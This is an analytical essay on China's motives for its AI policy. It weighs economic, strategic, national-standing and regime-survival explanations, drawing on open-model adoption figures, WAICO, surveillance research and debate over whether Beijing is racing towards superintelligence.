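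China suspended the October measures after a summit between Xi and Donald Trump. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), so it can still threaten to reimpose the measures in the next round of talks. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) reports that the licensing system introduced in April 2025 remained largely unchanged after another summit in May 2026.

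China imposed most of its recent mineral controls in response to American measures, much as Xi's 2020 sentence would lead one to expect. The commission could not find a similarly clear trigger for the limits on battery technology that China imposed in July 2025. It thought Beijing might have wanted them to use in bargaining or simply to protect valuable know-how.

AI models are a much less promising means of pressure. The commission lists six conditions under which a country is most exposed: it relies heavily on China, has no easy substitute, has no other ready supplier, needs the product for something vital, would wait a long time for new production, and cannot easily stockpile. Some places rely heavily on Chinese models, and the models may become vital as hospitals and banks adopt them, but the other four conditions are mostly unmet. A new mine takes 16.5 years on average to go from discovery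 to production, while an established AI developer can train a competing model in months. A carmaker has to keep buying magnets because every car uses them up, whereas a hospital can store a model on a few disks and run the same copy for years.

Chips are more like rare earths, because few companies can make them and buyers must replace them when they fail. If China one day exported AI chips as widely as it now exports solar panels, other countries' dependence on its AI would be much more worrying.

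The history of rare earths also shows that a supplier can gain leverage without planning to. The commission says dependence on Chinese factories was long "at least a byproduct" of an economic model that subsidised production and drove competitors out of business. China's leaders later became more deliberate about it. So even if Beijing has no plan today to use foreign reliance on its AI as leverage, later leaders could.

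### Di Dongsheng's advice

Di Dongsheng, a professor and deputy dean at Renmin University's School of International Studies in Beijing, has made one of the bluntest Chinese arguments for spreading AI abroad. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, translated by the newsletter Sinification, he argued that data and cash flow would decide the contest with the United States. More than six billion people live outside the two countries, and in his view the side whose AI uses their data and earns money from them will improve faster.

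Di therefore urged the state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI early. He listed systems ranging from driverless cars and household robots to surgical and military systems. He recommended a "land-grabbing" mentality, with sales "at a loss if necessary", and called for continually encouraging free and open models. He compared China's open approach to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", which meant winning over the outlying areas before challenging the centre.

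Di's motive is strategic, because he wants foreign users in order to beat the United States. But he wants them for their data and money, and he does not suggest threatening to cut them off. Giving models away, as he proposes, also conflicts with collecting data and money, because a bank that runs a free Chinese model on its own servers sends neither to China. Chinese companies would have to persuade foreign users to choose their cloud services and devices to get either, and the free models make those services and devices easier to do without.

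How much weight Di's view deserves depends partly on who listens to him. According to Sinification's profile, he has frequent exchanges with officials at the planning agency, the foreign and industry ministries and the Party's International Liaison Department, so some of them have probably heard his argument, though they may not have accepted it. Academics compete for officials' attention, and a bold proposal is a good way to get it. When Di writes that "we should" do something, he is recommending a policy, which suggests he thought the state was not yet doing enough of it. The essay reads as one scholar's opinions, since Di also tells investors to move out of AI into gold, silver and Chinese currency, and attributes China's strength in algorithms to ethnic talent.

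Di's essay is good evidence that a scholar with access to ministries can openly propose capturing foreign markets for AI, but only weak evidence that Xi has decided to do it. Arcesati, who introduced the translation, thought the scramble for land and data that Di wants was already beginning. The essay would look much more like policy if there were records of state-funded AI deals abroad losing money for years.

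### What Xi offered in Shanghai

Ten months after Di's essay, Xi made his own offer to other countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years. He said China would set up AI application centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also promised to let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. He tied the offer to open-source AI and to closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and called for closer coordination of technical standards.

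The training offer of 1,000 places a year is small. Shared equally among 130 developing countries, it would give each about eight. That might matter to a country with only a few dozen AI specialists, but it would not tie many of the world's engineers to Chinese tools. MAZU was operating in eight countries by the autumn of 2026 and on trial in more than 50, according to a summary of Chinese state media in InternetUA's *Відкриті китайські ШІ-моделі завантажили понад 10 мільярдів разів у світі* (2026). A government that switched off another country's storm warnings would badly damage its own reputation, so MAZU is much better suited to winning goodwill than to applying pressure.

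The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). WAICO will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, though WAICO was still settling its leadership and rules, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

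Thirty-five countries backed Washington's own statement on AI. Kazakhstan was the only country to join both, according to a person familiar with the American position, cited in AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026).

Specialists mostly saw a bid for influence. Caixin Global (2026) noted that WAICO operates outside the United Nations system and connected it with Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a strategy of wooing the Global South, the world's poorer and middle-income countries, and using their support to help set international rules. Kendra Schaefer went furthest. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she saw a rare chance for China to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning everything from chips to applications, and described WAICO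 as a way of pushing poorer countries towards it. But she noted that China's earlier attempts at such organisations had not been especially successful, and she wanted to see a broader range of members before she believed in this one.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, paid more attention to the countries receiving the offer. Most of the world has no leading AI laboratory, and she thought governments there would take seriously a promise that they won't be left out. She doubted Beijing would put equality and diversity ahead of its own political preferences, and gave the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model partly to avoid depending on Chinese ones.

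Schaefer identified an opportunity, but that does not show that Xi is pursuing it for that reason. In published accounts of the agreement, the signatories have not promised to buy Chinese technology. WAICO could still create some dependence through standards. If its members wrote purchasing rules that Chinese products already met, American and European companies would have to pay to adapt theirs. Such rules would also help Chinese exports, so they would not show whether China's motive was economic or strategic.

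### Who uses Chinese models

By November 2026, users around the world had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to industry ministry figures in People's Daily. In a spring 2026 report, Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, put the Chinese share of its downloads at 41 percent, ahead of the American share, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's.

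Download counts exaggerate use because a company may download the same model each time it starts a new machine. A curious student's download also counts the same as a hospital's. Many of the downloads come from within China.

Figures for computing traffic are better, though they cover only part of the market. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send work to many different models, measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. In one week of August 2026, Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and American models handled 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). By mid-November the weekly Chinese figure was 119.1 trillion, or about 17 trillion a day. That is roughly 3 percent of the 500 trillion tokens that People's Daily reports for daily use within China. OpenRouter attracts developers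 who like to compare prices, and its figures leave out large customers who buy directly from American companies and everyone who runs a Chinese model privately.

The most telling evidence comes from South Korea, an American ally with capable AI companies of its own. A Korean think tank examined 1,845 models that accounts based in the country published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Developers had built 49.3 percent of them on Chinese models and 35.9 percent on American ones (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2 percent and the American share 79.5 percent. The study counted published models, many of which may have few users.

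Some large European companies have adopted Chinese AI models. Xinhua reported from a technology conference in Lisbon that the British financial company Revolut had replaced coding assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic with Zhipu's open GLM models for about 2,000 engineers, cutting the cost of its AI calls by almost 90 percent. The French telecoms company Orange, the carmaker Renault and Germany's Siemens use Chinese models alongside American and European ones. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on the Chinese model Qwen, and the Chinese developer ModelBest is helping to train a national model for Laos.

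Chinese state media reported most of these numbers, and they have a strong incentive to choose flattering ones. But the Korean figures, which come from a foreign study, also show that foreign developers now use Chinese models on a large scale.

These figures are also evidence that users can leave. American models lost more than half their share of new South Korean releases in under three years because developers starting a project could pick a different model. Revolut moved thousands of engineers' work away from two of the world's strongest AI companies. Chinese developers gained these users because switching was easy, and could lose them for the same reason.

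### A model that nobody can recall

People who doubt that China is creating dependence point out that nobody can take back a downloaded model. If Alibaba closed tomorrow, the Qwen models on Singaporean and Ugandan computers would still work. This is the strongest objection to treating open models as leverage, but it weakens somewhat over time. AI models go out of date within months, and a user who cannot get new versions falls behind competitors who can. Beijing could stop the release of new versions, and Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were weighing limits on overseas access to some leading models.

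Even then, the pressure on a foreign user could be no greater than the cost of the next best alternative. If Revolut lost access to new GLM models and went back to American ones at the old price, its AI calls would cost nearly ten times as much. But the company paid that price before and would go on trading, whereas a factory that runs out of magnets has to stop. Poorer countries are more exposed, because they might not be able to afford the best AI after a tenfold price rise. But they could keep using the models they already had while they looked for another supplier.

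The companies also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. A free model attracts developers, some of whom later pay for cloud computing, tools to run AI agents or help adapting the model. People's Daily describes this as a way to earn a sustainable income. An AI investor in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) says Chinese models' progress abroad could take future revenue from American companies that keep their models closed. Few people see the open models released by Meta and Google as evidence that Washington wanted to make the world dependent.

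This objection explains what the companies do, but not why the Party allows and praises it. It also suggests that the policy may not last. Schaefer points out that larger models cost more to train, which tempts companies to close them and charge for access. Foreign customers of a closed Chinese model would be in a much weaker position than Qwen's users are today, even if the company had closed it only to cover its costs.

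### Depending less on America

Many foreign buyers see Chinese models as a way to become less dependent. In June 2026 the US government abruptly pulled Anthropic's most advanced models over security concerns. The models returned within weeks, but foreign customers had seen that Washington could take away a tool they were paying for. European companies told the French news agency AFP that running Chinese models on their own servers lets them keep control of their data and costs. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face and whose business gains from open models, made a sound argument that a technology company would not want to hand its core abilities to a "black box" it can't control.

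A company that can use both American and Chinese models is harder for either government to threaten than one that relies on a single supplier. Orange, Renault and Siemens seem able to use both. A country that replaced every American service with a Chinese one would still be vulnerable, but to pressure from the Chinese government instead of the American one.

Beijing could welcome this outcome for strategic reasons even if it gained no hold over anyone. If other countries can get good AI without American permission, Washington loses a means of putting pressure on them and on China. Di likewise wrote that China's approach keeps thwarting the "monopolistic ambitions" of American companies. Free models suit that purpose well, since they would still protect their users from American pressure even if those users stopped trusting China, but they are a poor way to create a Chinese monopoly. China's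 open-model policy is therefore better evidence of a wish to weaken American control over AI than of a plan to cut other countries off, though it is also consistent with simply wanting to sell cloud services. That judgement would change if China began to export AI mainly as closed models on Chinese chips, with the seller holding customers' data.

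## Do national standing and Party rule explain more than either?

The wish to escape foreign control over technology has a long history in China. In the Party's account, China missed the industrial revolution, and industrialized countries used their steamships and guns against it. Britain won the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, took Hong Kong and forced Chinese ports open. Other powers imposed "unequal treaties" of their own, and Japan took Taiwan in 1895. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and about a twentieth in 1950. Chinese schools teach the period from the Opium War to 1949 as the "century of humiliation", which the Party says it ended when it took power.

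Leaders who took that history seriously might want China to be first in AI even if the economy were booming and war seemed unlikely. That could explain why, in 2017, the State Council was already aiming for China to lead the world in AI. The leaders might also want AI as a way to keep the Party in power.

### Xi's warning

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) told his audience in Shanghai that the steam engine, electricity and the internet had each made a giant leap in development possible. He then called on countries to help the Global South with AI and "prevent creating new historical injustice". The warning literally concerns poorer countries that might miss out, but analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) also traced it to a long-standing domestic story about the consequences of falling behind in a technological revolution.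 The word "new" implies an older injustice that Chinese listeners would recognise.

Xi also had more immediate reasons to talk about injustice. Ma reported that Donald Trump had just accused China, in a televised address, of compromising election data on a huge scale. Xi wants former colonies to join a new organisation in Shanghai, which gives him good reason to present China as a fellow victim. The speech is therefore better evidence of how Xi uses the history than of how much it moves him.

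He put the point more plainly at home in 2018, when he said that AI would affect whether China "can seize the opportunity of the new technological revolution", according to Liu and Tan's *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026).

### Science as a way to build the state

Nicholas Bequelin, a specialist on human rights in China, argues in *Shooting the Suns* (The Ideas Letter, 2026) that China's approach to AI comes from its own history, including science's role in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse. He traces the idea to Kang Youwei, a reformer who fled into exile after a palace coup in 1898. Many of Kang's contemporaries blamed China's weakness on its culture, but Kang, who had travelled widely in Asia, Europe and the United States, thought the country lacked material power. He wanted the state to send students abroad and apply what they learned to industry,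 infrastructure and the armed forces, especially the navy.

Bequelin sees Deng Xiaoping's programme as much the same prescription, since Deng expected science to drive progress in agriculture, industry and defence. The Beijing subway shows how the mood changed. The army built the first line, partly to deter a Soviet attack, and for a time kept it for its own use. When the city opened a second line in 1984, one station had a mural of China's "Four Great Inventions" (papermaking, printing, the compass and gunpowder). Passengers could take it as a reminder that their country had once led the world.

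Later shocks from abroad reinforced the lesson. The 1991 Gulf War convinced Chinese officers that they were decades behind the Americans, and in 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American electronic spying. Bequelin thinks these events sped up China's work on its own satellite navigation and cyber capabilities. After DeepSeek, despite the limits on chips, released a model that rivaled the leading American ones, a popular Chinese post called it a "demon-revealing mirror" held up to American hegemony. In Chinese folklore, such mirrors expose spirits in disguise.

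This history helps explain why people in Beijing might find it dangerous to be second. But most of it reflects a long-standing strategic motive. Kang wanted a navy so that foreigners could no longer coerce China, and a government that launches its own navigation satellites to avoid coercion has the same motive. National standing is a separate motive only if leaders want recognition for its own sake. China's rover on the far side of the moon is a fairly clear example, since it earns no money and has little defensive value. AI Plus fits much less well, because few foreigners will admire China for using AI to schedule maintenance at steel mills.

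The official story also leaves out the damage the Party did to Chinese science. Mao promised in 1957 to overtake Britain, but during the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, the Party closed schools and universities. Liu and Tan write that the turmoil paralysed research institutions, while leaders specifically protected scientists working on nuclear weapons and missiles. If the leaders had mainly wanted scientific greatness, they would have had reason to protect biologists and mathematicians too.

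According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 2017 AI plan came out of a wider economic strategy that emphasised new drivers of growth, and China's leaders saw AI as another field in which state direction could help close the technological gap with the United States. National pride may have made that gap harder to bear, but growth and rivalry, both more recent concerns than the Opium War, were reason enough for officials to want to close it.

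### What Balakrishnan put to Rudd

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, offered Rudd the national-standing explanation in a public conversation on 25 September 2026. Garekar reported him as saying that China had endured more than a century of humiliation because it missed the industrial revolution, and "has absolutely no intention of missing it again". He thought the drive was not just about being "number one or number two". He imagined the Chinese as believing that their turn had come, that they had the talent and that nobody should get in the way, and as asking only for a level playing field and access to technology.

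Balakrishnan said he was "projecting into China's motivations", so this was an informed guess rather than a report of what Chinese officials had told him. His country also trades heavily with both China and the United States, so he has an interest in describing China's ambitions in terms Americans can accept.

Rudd answered that China was building its success on an "unlevel playing field", and repeated his argument that it relies too heavily on state-driven investment and exports. Balakrishnan replied that even without any subsidies, China would still have its scientists, and its AI companies would still compete so fiercely at home that they had to produce cheap, efficient models. Rudd accepted this and agreed that scientific brilliance was at work as well as subsidies. But he maintained that the subsidies lead to global overcapacity, which had brought on the American tariffs and was close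 to provoking a similar reaction in Europe.

Rudd's concession was about why Chinese AI is good, not why the Party wants it. In Garekar's account, he neither accepted nor rejected the claim about China's memory of the nineteenth century. His argument about subsidies is not evidence for or against that claim, because a government can sincerely believe it is making up for an old injustice while its cheap exports close factories in Germany.

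If Balakrishnan is right that Beijing asks only for fair access, the United States could ease the rivalry by lifting its limits on chips, but if Xi wants to carry China past the West, as Rudd thinks, more chips would help him do it. China's order to its largest AI firms in 2025 not to buy from Nvidia counts somewhat against Balakrishnan, since a government that wanted only access would presumably have let them buy. But the memory of humiliation could also explain the order, because leaders who expect foreigners to exploit China's weakness would not want to depend on an American supplier.

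### Surveillance, censorship and administration

In his essay for The Ideas Letter, Bequelin traces the Party's political interest in technology to *shehui guanli*, or "managing society", the view that society is unstable by nature and needs constant watching. After the mass protests of 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union, Chinese leaders concluded that they had to find grievances before they turned into political challenges.

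Facial recognition suits that purpose well. The software turns each face a camera records into a string of numbers and compares it with strings made from identity photographs. Police can follow one person across a city, or list who attended a protest, without paying officers to watch thousands of screens. The security apparatus can combine such records with commercial data on the movements, contacts and spending of people on its list of "target populations". Under "grid management", officials also divide neighbourhoods into small blocks and monitor each through cameras, police databases and residents' committees.

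The authorities have gone furthest in Xinjiang, a western region with a large Uyghur population. By some estimates, they have detained up to a tenth of the 11 million people there who are not Han Chinese since 2016. They also fed personal and biometric data into an algorithmic system that sorted people for imprisonment, indoctrination or surveillance.

Censors can use AI to judge what a post means, whereas older filters only searched for banned words. But chatbots can also produce answers that the Party forbids. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Party therefore has a reason to want good Chinese chatbots, apart from exports or war, because people who have one are less likely to look for a foreign one. Bequelin describes a similar policy in the early years of the internet, when the authorities encouraged domestic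 copies of foreign platforms to make the originals less appealing.

AI can also help with ordinary administration. Officials who learn early that a river is polluted or a hospital is overcrowded can act before anyone protests, which helps residents as well as the Party. The same system could also identify whoever organises a petition about the river, so it's often impossible to separate better government from tighter control.

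### The AI-tocracy study

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues tested whether local authorities buy AI for political control, whether it works, and how the contracts affect the companies that win them. They collected 9,267 reports of local unrest (protests, political demands and threats) in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, picking out purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. They identified 28,023 contracts with public security agencies, such as local police departments. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

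They first tested whether unrest leads to purchases in prefectures, the level of government below the province. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a figure varies), contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts after 18 more incidents, in prefectures that averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for police technology, which would make the link misleading. To address this, the economists also used the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but is unlikely to affect what the police buy months later in any other way. When they counted only the unrest that weather helped to predict, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

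It was harder to tell whether the technology reduced later unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists looked at how each prefecture responded to weather that tends to bring people out. Where the police had already bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had bought surveillance cameras as well, the reduction was more than half. Purchases by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, though, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about half.

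The economists also found that in the two years after its first public security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that the contracts gave companies access to government data, which they could use to train products for shops as well as police stations. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in such places came from another kind of agency, which roughly tripled the likelihood from a very low base.

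These results are strong evidence that local authorities buy AI for political control. They also suggest that such purchases can help the economy, at least in this industry, although the economists could not tell whether facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

The study is much weaker evidence about national AI policy today. Its contracts end in 2019, before large language models became the centre of that policy, and it covers only facial recognition. The main analysis leaves out purchases by the central and provincial governments, though in Xinjiang the provincial government issued almost 40 percent of the public security contracts. The economists inferred the political motive from timing, because the contracts do not record one. A police chief who buys cameras after a protest may be protecting his own career as much as the Party, and his decision shows little about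 what the Politburo wants from data centres. Beraja and colleagues warned against reading their results as proof that China's AI innovation is rooted mainly in repression.

### Does the policy look inward?

Liu and Tan, political scientists at Wuhan University, argue that China's AI drive has less to do with global dominance than with "inward-looking self-actualization". In their view, the Sage-King tradition, an ancient ideal of rulers whose wisdom entitles them to order society, makes strong state leadership of technology seem legitimate to the Chinese public. They also think that nations try to become an idealised version of their own past. For China this is the Great Union (*datong*), both a founding myth and an ideal of government, and they see technology as the means of reaching it.

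This argument is a useful answer to the assumption that a country that badly wants AI must want to rule others. But it is difficult to test, and a constant tradition cannot easily explain changes in policy. The Sage-King ideal does not explain why the Party closed the universities and later, under Deng, put scientists back at the centre of its plans.

Much of Liu and Tan's own history of Chinese science policy also suggests external motives. They describe a military-industrial period under Mao, when the Soviet launch of Sputnik made defence technology more urgent, and a market-oriented period from 1978. They say that since 2012 China's leaders have made technology part of national security. They quote Xi in 2021 calling innovation "the main battleground of international strategic competition", which is hard to reconcile with a policy driven mainly by domestic concerns.

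They also cite the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, who argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. If he is right, some of the talk about foreign rivals has a domestic purpose, and outsiders who read it as foreign policy will overrate the strategic motive. But leaders may also believe the threat is real, even if they use it to mobilise people at home.

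### Party survival and the other motives

Rudd places Party rule first among Xi's priorities, and the other motives can fairly easily be understood as serving it. Growth keeps people content, and Bequelin calls economic development "the ultimate social pacifier". Military strength stops foreign governments from coercing the Party, and national standing supports its claim to have ended the century of humiliation. On this view, the leaders pursue economic and strategic goals because they want the regime to survive.

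But if every policy serves survival, survival cannot explain why the leaders chose one policy over another. American presidents also hope new data centres will win them votes, but few people would call American AI policy mainly electoral. The survival account is informative only if it predicts choices that leaders seeking growth or strength would not make.

Suppose China's leaders had to choose between two ways of spreading AI. The first would add a full percentage point to annual growth but let citizens organise out of officials' sight. The second would add half a point and leave the Party's control intact. Leaders would choose the first if they cared most about national wealth or power, and the second if they put the Party's survival above both. Content rules for chatbots and the crackdown on technology firms that began in 2020 look like choices of the second kind. But Bequelin notes that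 the Party never aimed for total censorship, partly because China needed some openness to catch up in science.

Employment could provide a harder test. Balakrishnan told Rudd that an ageing, shrinking population gives Beijing a reason to deploy AI rapidly, but that going too fast could worsen youth unemployment and lead to unrest. He added that higher productivity may not raise wages as it once did in the West, because a company can now make huge gains without hiring thousands of workers. If the leaders held back automation to protect jobs, even at the expense of growth and their position against the United States, that would be strong evidence that the Party's survival comes first. If they pressed ahead despite high unemployment, their motive would be harder to interpret, since they might simply trust the police to contain any protests.

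The wish to watch and censor citizens cannot explain the whole AI drive. Beraja and colleagues noted that Chinese companies held the top four places in an American government ranking of facial-recognition accuracy. If the Party had wanted AI only for surveillance, it could have stopped there, since it already had some of the best tools in the world. Language models give censors and administrators further reasons to want AI, but those uses don't require the best model in the world.

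Even if survival is the leaders' deepest aim, they have to judge what threatens it most. Leaders who worry about jobless graduates and falling house prices will put AI into factories and services, while those who worry about an American embargo will put money into chips. Whether the motive is mainly economic or mainly strategic depends on which danger they fear more, and that could well differ between a recession and a crisis over Taiwan.

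## Is Beijing trying to build superintelligence first?

Police cameras, clinics and factories can run on AI that is a year behind the best. A government has much more reason to insist on the best model if it thinks whoever gets far enough ahead will stay ahead. Many people at the leading American AI companies believe this, and they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost any intellectual task, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

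They reason that an AI good enough to do AI research would let a laboratory build the next one faster. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind an American one and both progress at the same steady pace. The American laboratory then builds an AI that triples its pace. When the Chinese laboratory builds an equivalent AI six months later, the American one has made 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If each new model speeds up research again, the gap keeps growing.

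Leaders who believed this and wanted a decisive lead over rivals would put as many chips as possible into one huge training effort. Leaders who wanted growth would more likely spread those chips among hospitals, factories and software companies, because AI raises output only where people use it. They might want superintelligence too, since it could transform an economy, but they would care less about getting it first.

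A race to superintelligence would be strong evidence that Beijing's motive is strategic, but its motive could be strategic even if it isn't racing. Leaders would also put wide use of AI first if they shared Jeffrey Ding's view that countries gain power by spreading a technology, or if they thought superintelligence was a long way off.

### Kyle Chan's case for different goals

Kyle Chan, a foreign policy fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks it is hard to call the AI contest a race because the United States and China want different things. In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), a podcast interview released as Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, he said American companies were betting enormous sums on reaching AGI, perhaps soon. He argued that China is running "multiple races". One is for better models, and he put the best Chinese ones three to nine months behind.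 He said China is also trying to make models cheaper to run, get them to as many users as possible, and build AI into machines, especially robots.

Chan connects these goals to China's shortage of workers. Young people avoid factory jobs, but the leaders don't want to give up manufacturing. He also sees a precedent in how Beijing treated the internet, which it was eager to build into schools, health care and government services. In his view, Chinese officials lack the "transcendent view of technology" he finds in Silicon Valley.

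Chan's most specific evidence concerns the H200, a chip one step below Nvidia's best, which Trump allowed the company to sell to China. Chan said Chinese AI companies badly wanted it, but Beijing was reluctant to depend on the United States. He argued that a government racing to build AGI would have bought as many as it could before Washington reversed the decision. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

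Chan also doubts that China has a secret AGI project, because such a project would need so much electricity and construction that American analysts, who already watch China's nuclear build-up closely, would notice. He still worries about Chinese cyberattacks and would keep the existing export controls.

Two other specialists made a similar case in a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology. Selina Xu, a technology analyst, pointed out that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment noted that Beijing tells local officials to subsidise AI applications that suit their area. He said that even with five million leading chips, probably more than China had, a government planning a crash programme would be unlikely to encourage every province to use them up. These instructions are better evidence than a speech, because local officials are likely to act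 on them.

Sheehan would not rule out a hidden stockpile of chips in a bunker in western China. The podcast's host, Tristan Harris, recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when an American government report credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range missiles. He said it had four, and that the mistaken fear helped start an arms race. American intelligence has also underestimated Soviet progress. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, several years before the CIA thought it likely.

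### What Chinese laboratories say they want

Some Chinese developers sound much more like their American rivals. Sheehan said DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, believes that AGI may arrive in the not too distant future and that computing power will play a large part in it. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further at a conference in September 2025, calling AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

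Such statements can help a company recruit researchers and raise money. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it benefits if customers expect AI to need more computing power. Liang's statements are harder to dismiss as marketing, because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and gives its models away. However, Chan said in May 2026 that the company was preparing to take outside investment.

A founder's ambition can influence what officials think, even though it is distinct from the Party's. Sheehan, who traces the ideas in Chinese AI regulations to their origins, found that the internet company Tencent had promoted the term "deep synthesis" because it disliked talk of deepfakes. The term became the title of a regulation. A belief in AGI could spread from companies to ministries in the same way. Chan recalled that policymakers in Beijing had already worried about falling behind, first after AlphaGo's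 victory and again after the release of ChatGPT.

Xi's language about AI has become grander than that of AI Plus. In July 2026 he compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which shows that he expects it to matter enormously, but not that he expects superintelligence. All three changed the world by spreading through whole economies over decades, and countries that adopted them late could still catch up. A leader who thinks of AI this way has good reason to fear missing it altogether, but less reason to worry about being six months behind.

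### Lack of interest or lack of chips?

China may also emphasise practical uses because it lacks the chips for anything more ambitious. Chan acknowledges that Chinese companies work on efficiency partly because of American limits on chips, and Xu said much the same of DeepSeek. *US-China*, published in November 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributed America's clear lead in frontier models to its dominance in computing power. It also described continuing efforts to get around the limits. American prosecutors allege that one smuggling scheme sent about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, and a Chinese start-up rented restricted chips from an Indonesian firm. Chinese buyers evidently want more computing power than they can legally get, though they could want it for ordinary services as well as for AGI.

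The shortage complicates Chan's argument about the H200. Leaders who expected a long race might refuse second-best American chips so that Chinese chipmakers would have customers and grow. They would fall further behind now to gain a supply that nobody could cut off later. Chan takes the refusal as a sign that Beijing sees AI as a medium- to long-term bet. The refusal is good evidence against a sprint to superintelligence, but much weaker evidence against an ambition to build it eventually.

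Scarcity doesn't fully explain AI Plus either. A government that badly wants something but is short of resources usually concentrates what it has, as China's leaders did when they protected weapons scientists during the Cultural Revolution. If today's leaders felt the same way about superintelligence, they could try to pool the country's best chips in one or two laboratories. Instead they have encouraged every province to use AI. But they may have calculated that even all of China's chips would be too few, in which case spreading them out would make sense whatever they hoped to do later.

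The clearest test would come if Chinese factories began making advanced chips in large numbers. If Beijing then directed a large share of them to a few laboratories to train the biggest possible models, its earlier restraint would seem to have come from a lack of chips. If most went to companies that serve ordinary users, that would support Chan, who guessed that Beijing, given the best American chips, would follow its current plan on a larger scale.

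Greater secrecy would be another sign, because a government that expected superintelligence soon would have reason to stop its laboratories from publishing their methods and models, and to keep their researchers in the country. There are hints of this. Harris mentioned that the authorities had begun to track the passports of DeepSeek employees, and by July 2026 they were considering limits on overseas access to some leading models. But governments also take such steps to protect ordinary trade secrets, and Chinese companies still publish a great deal.

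A third test would be Beijing's response if American laboratories began to pull away. Leaders who saw AI mainly as a tool for industry could tolerate a two-year gap as long as Chinese models kept improving, but those who feared a permanent American advantage would probably reorganise the whole effort, even if that meant sacrificing the AI Plus targets.

There is fairly strong evidence that Beijing is not currently running a crash programme to build superintelligence, but it does not show what China's leaders would do if they had enough chips for one.

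### Talks with Washington

Beijing's behavior in talks on catastrophic risk is another clue to its aims. A government would be reluctant to slow its own laboratories, but happy to see a rival slow down, if it thought that building superintelligence first would be decisive.

After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (quoted in Wong, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that the two sides had signed nothing by mid-September.

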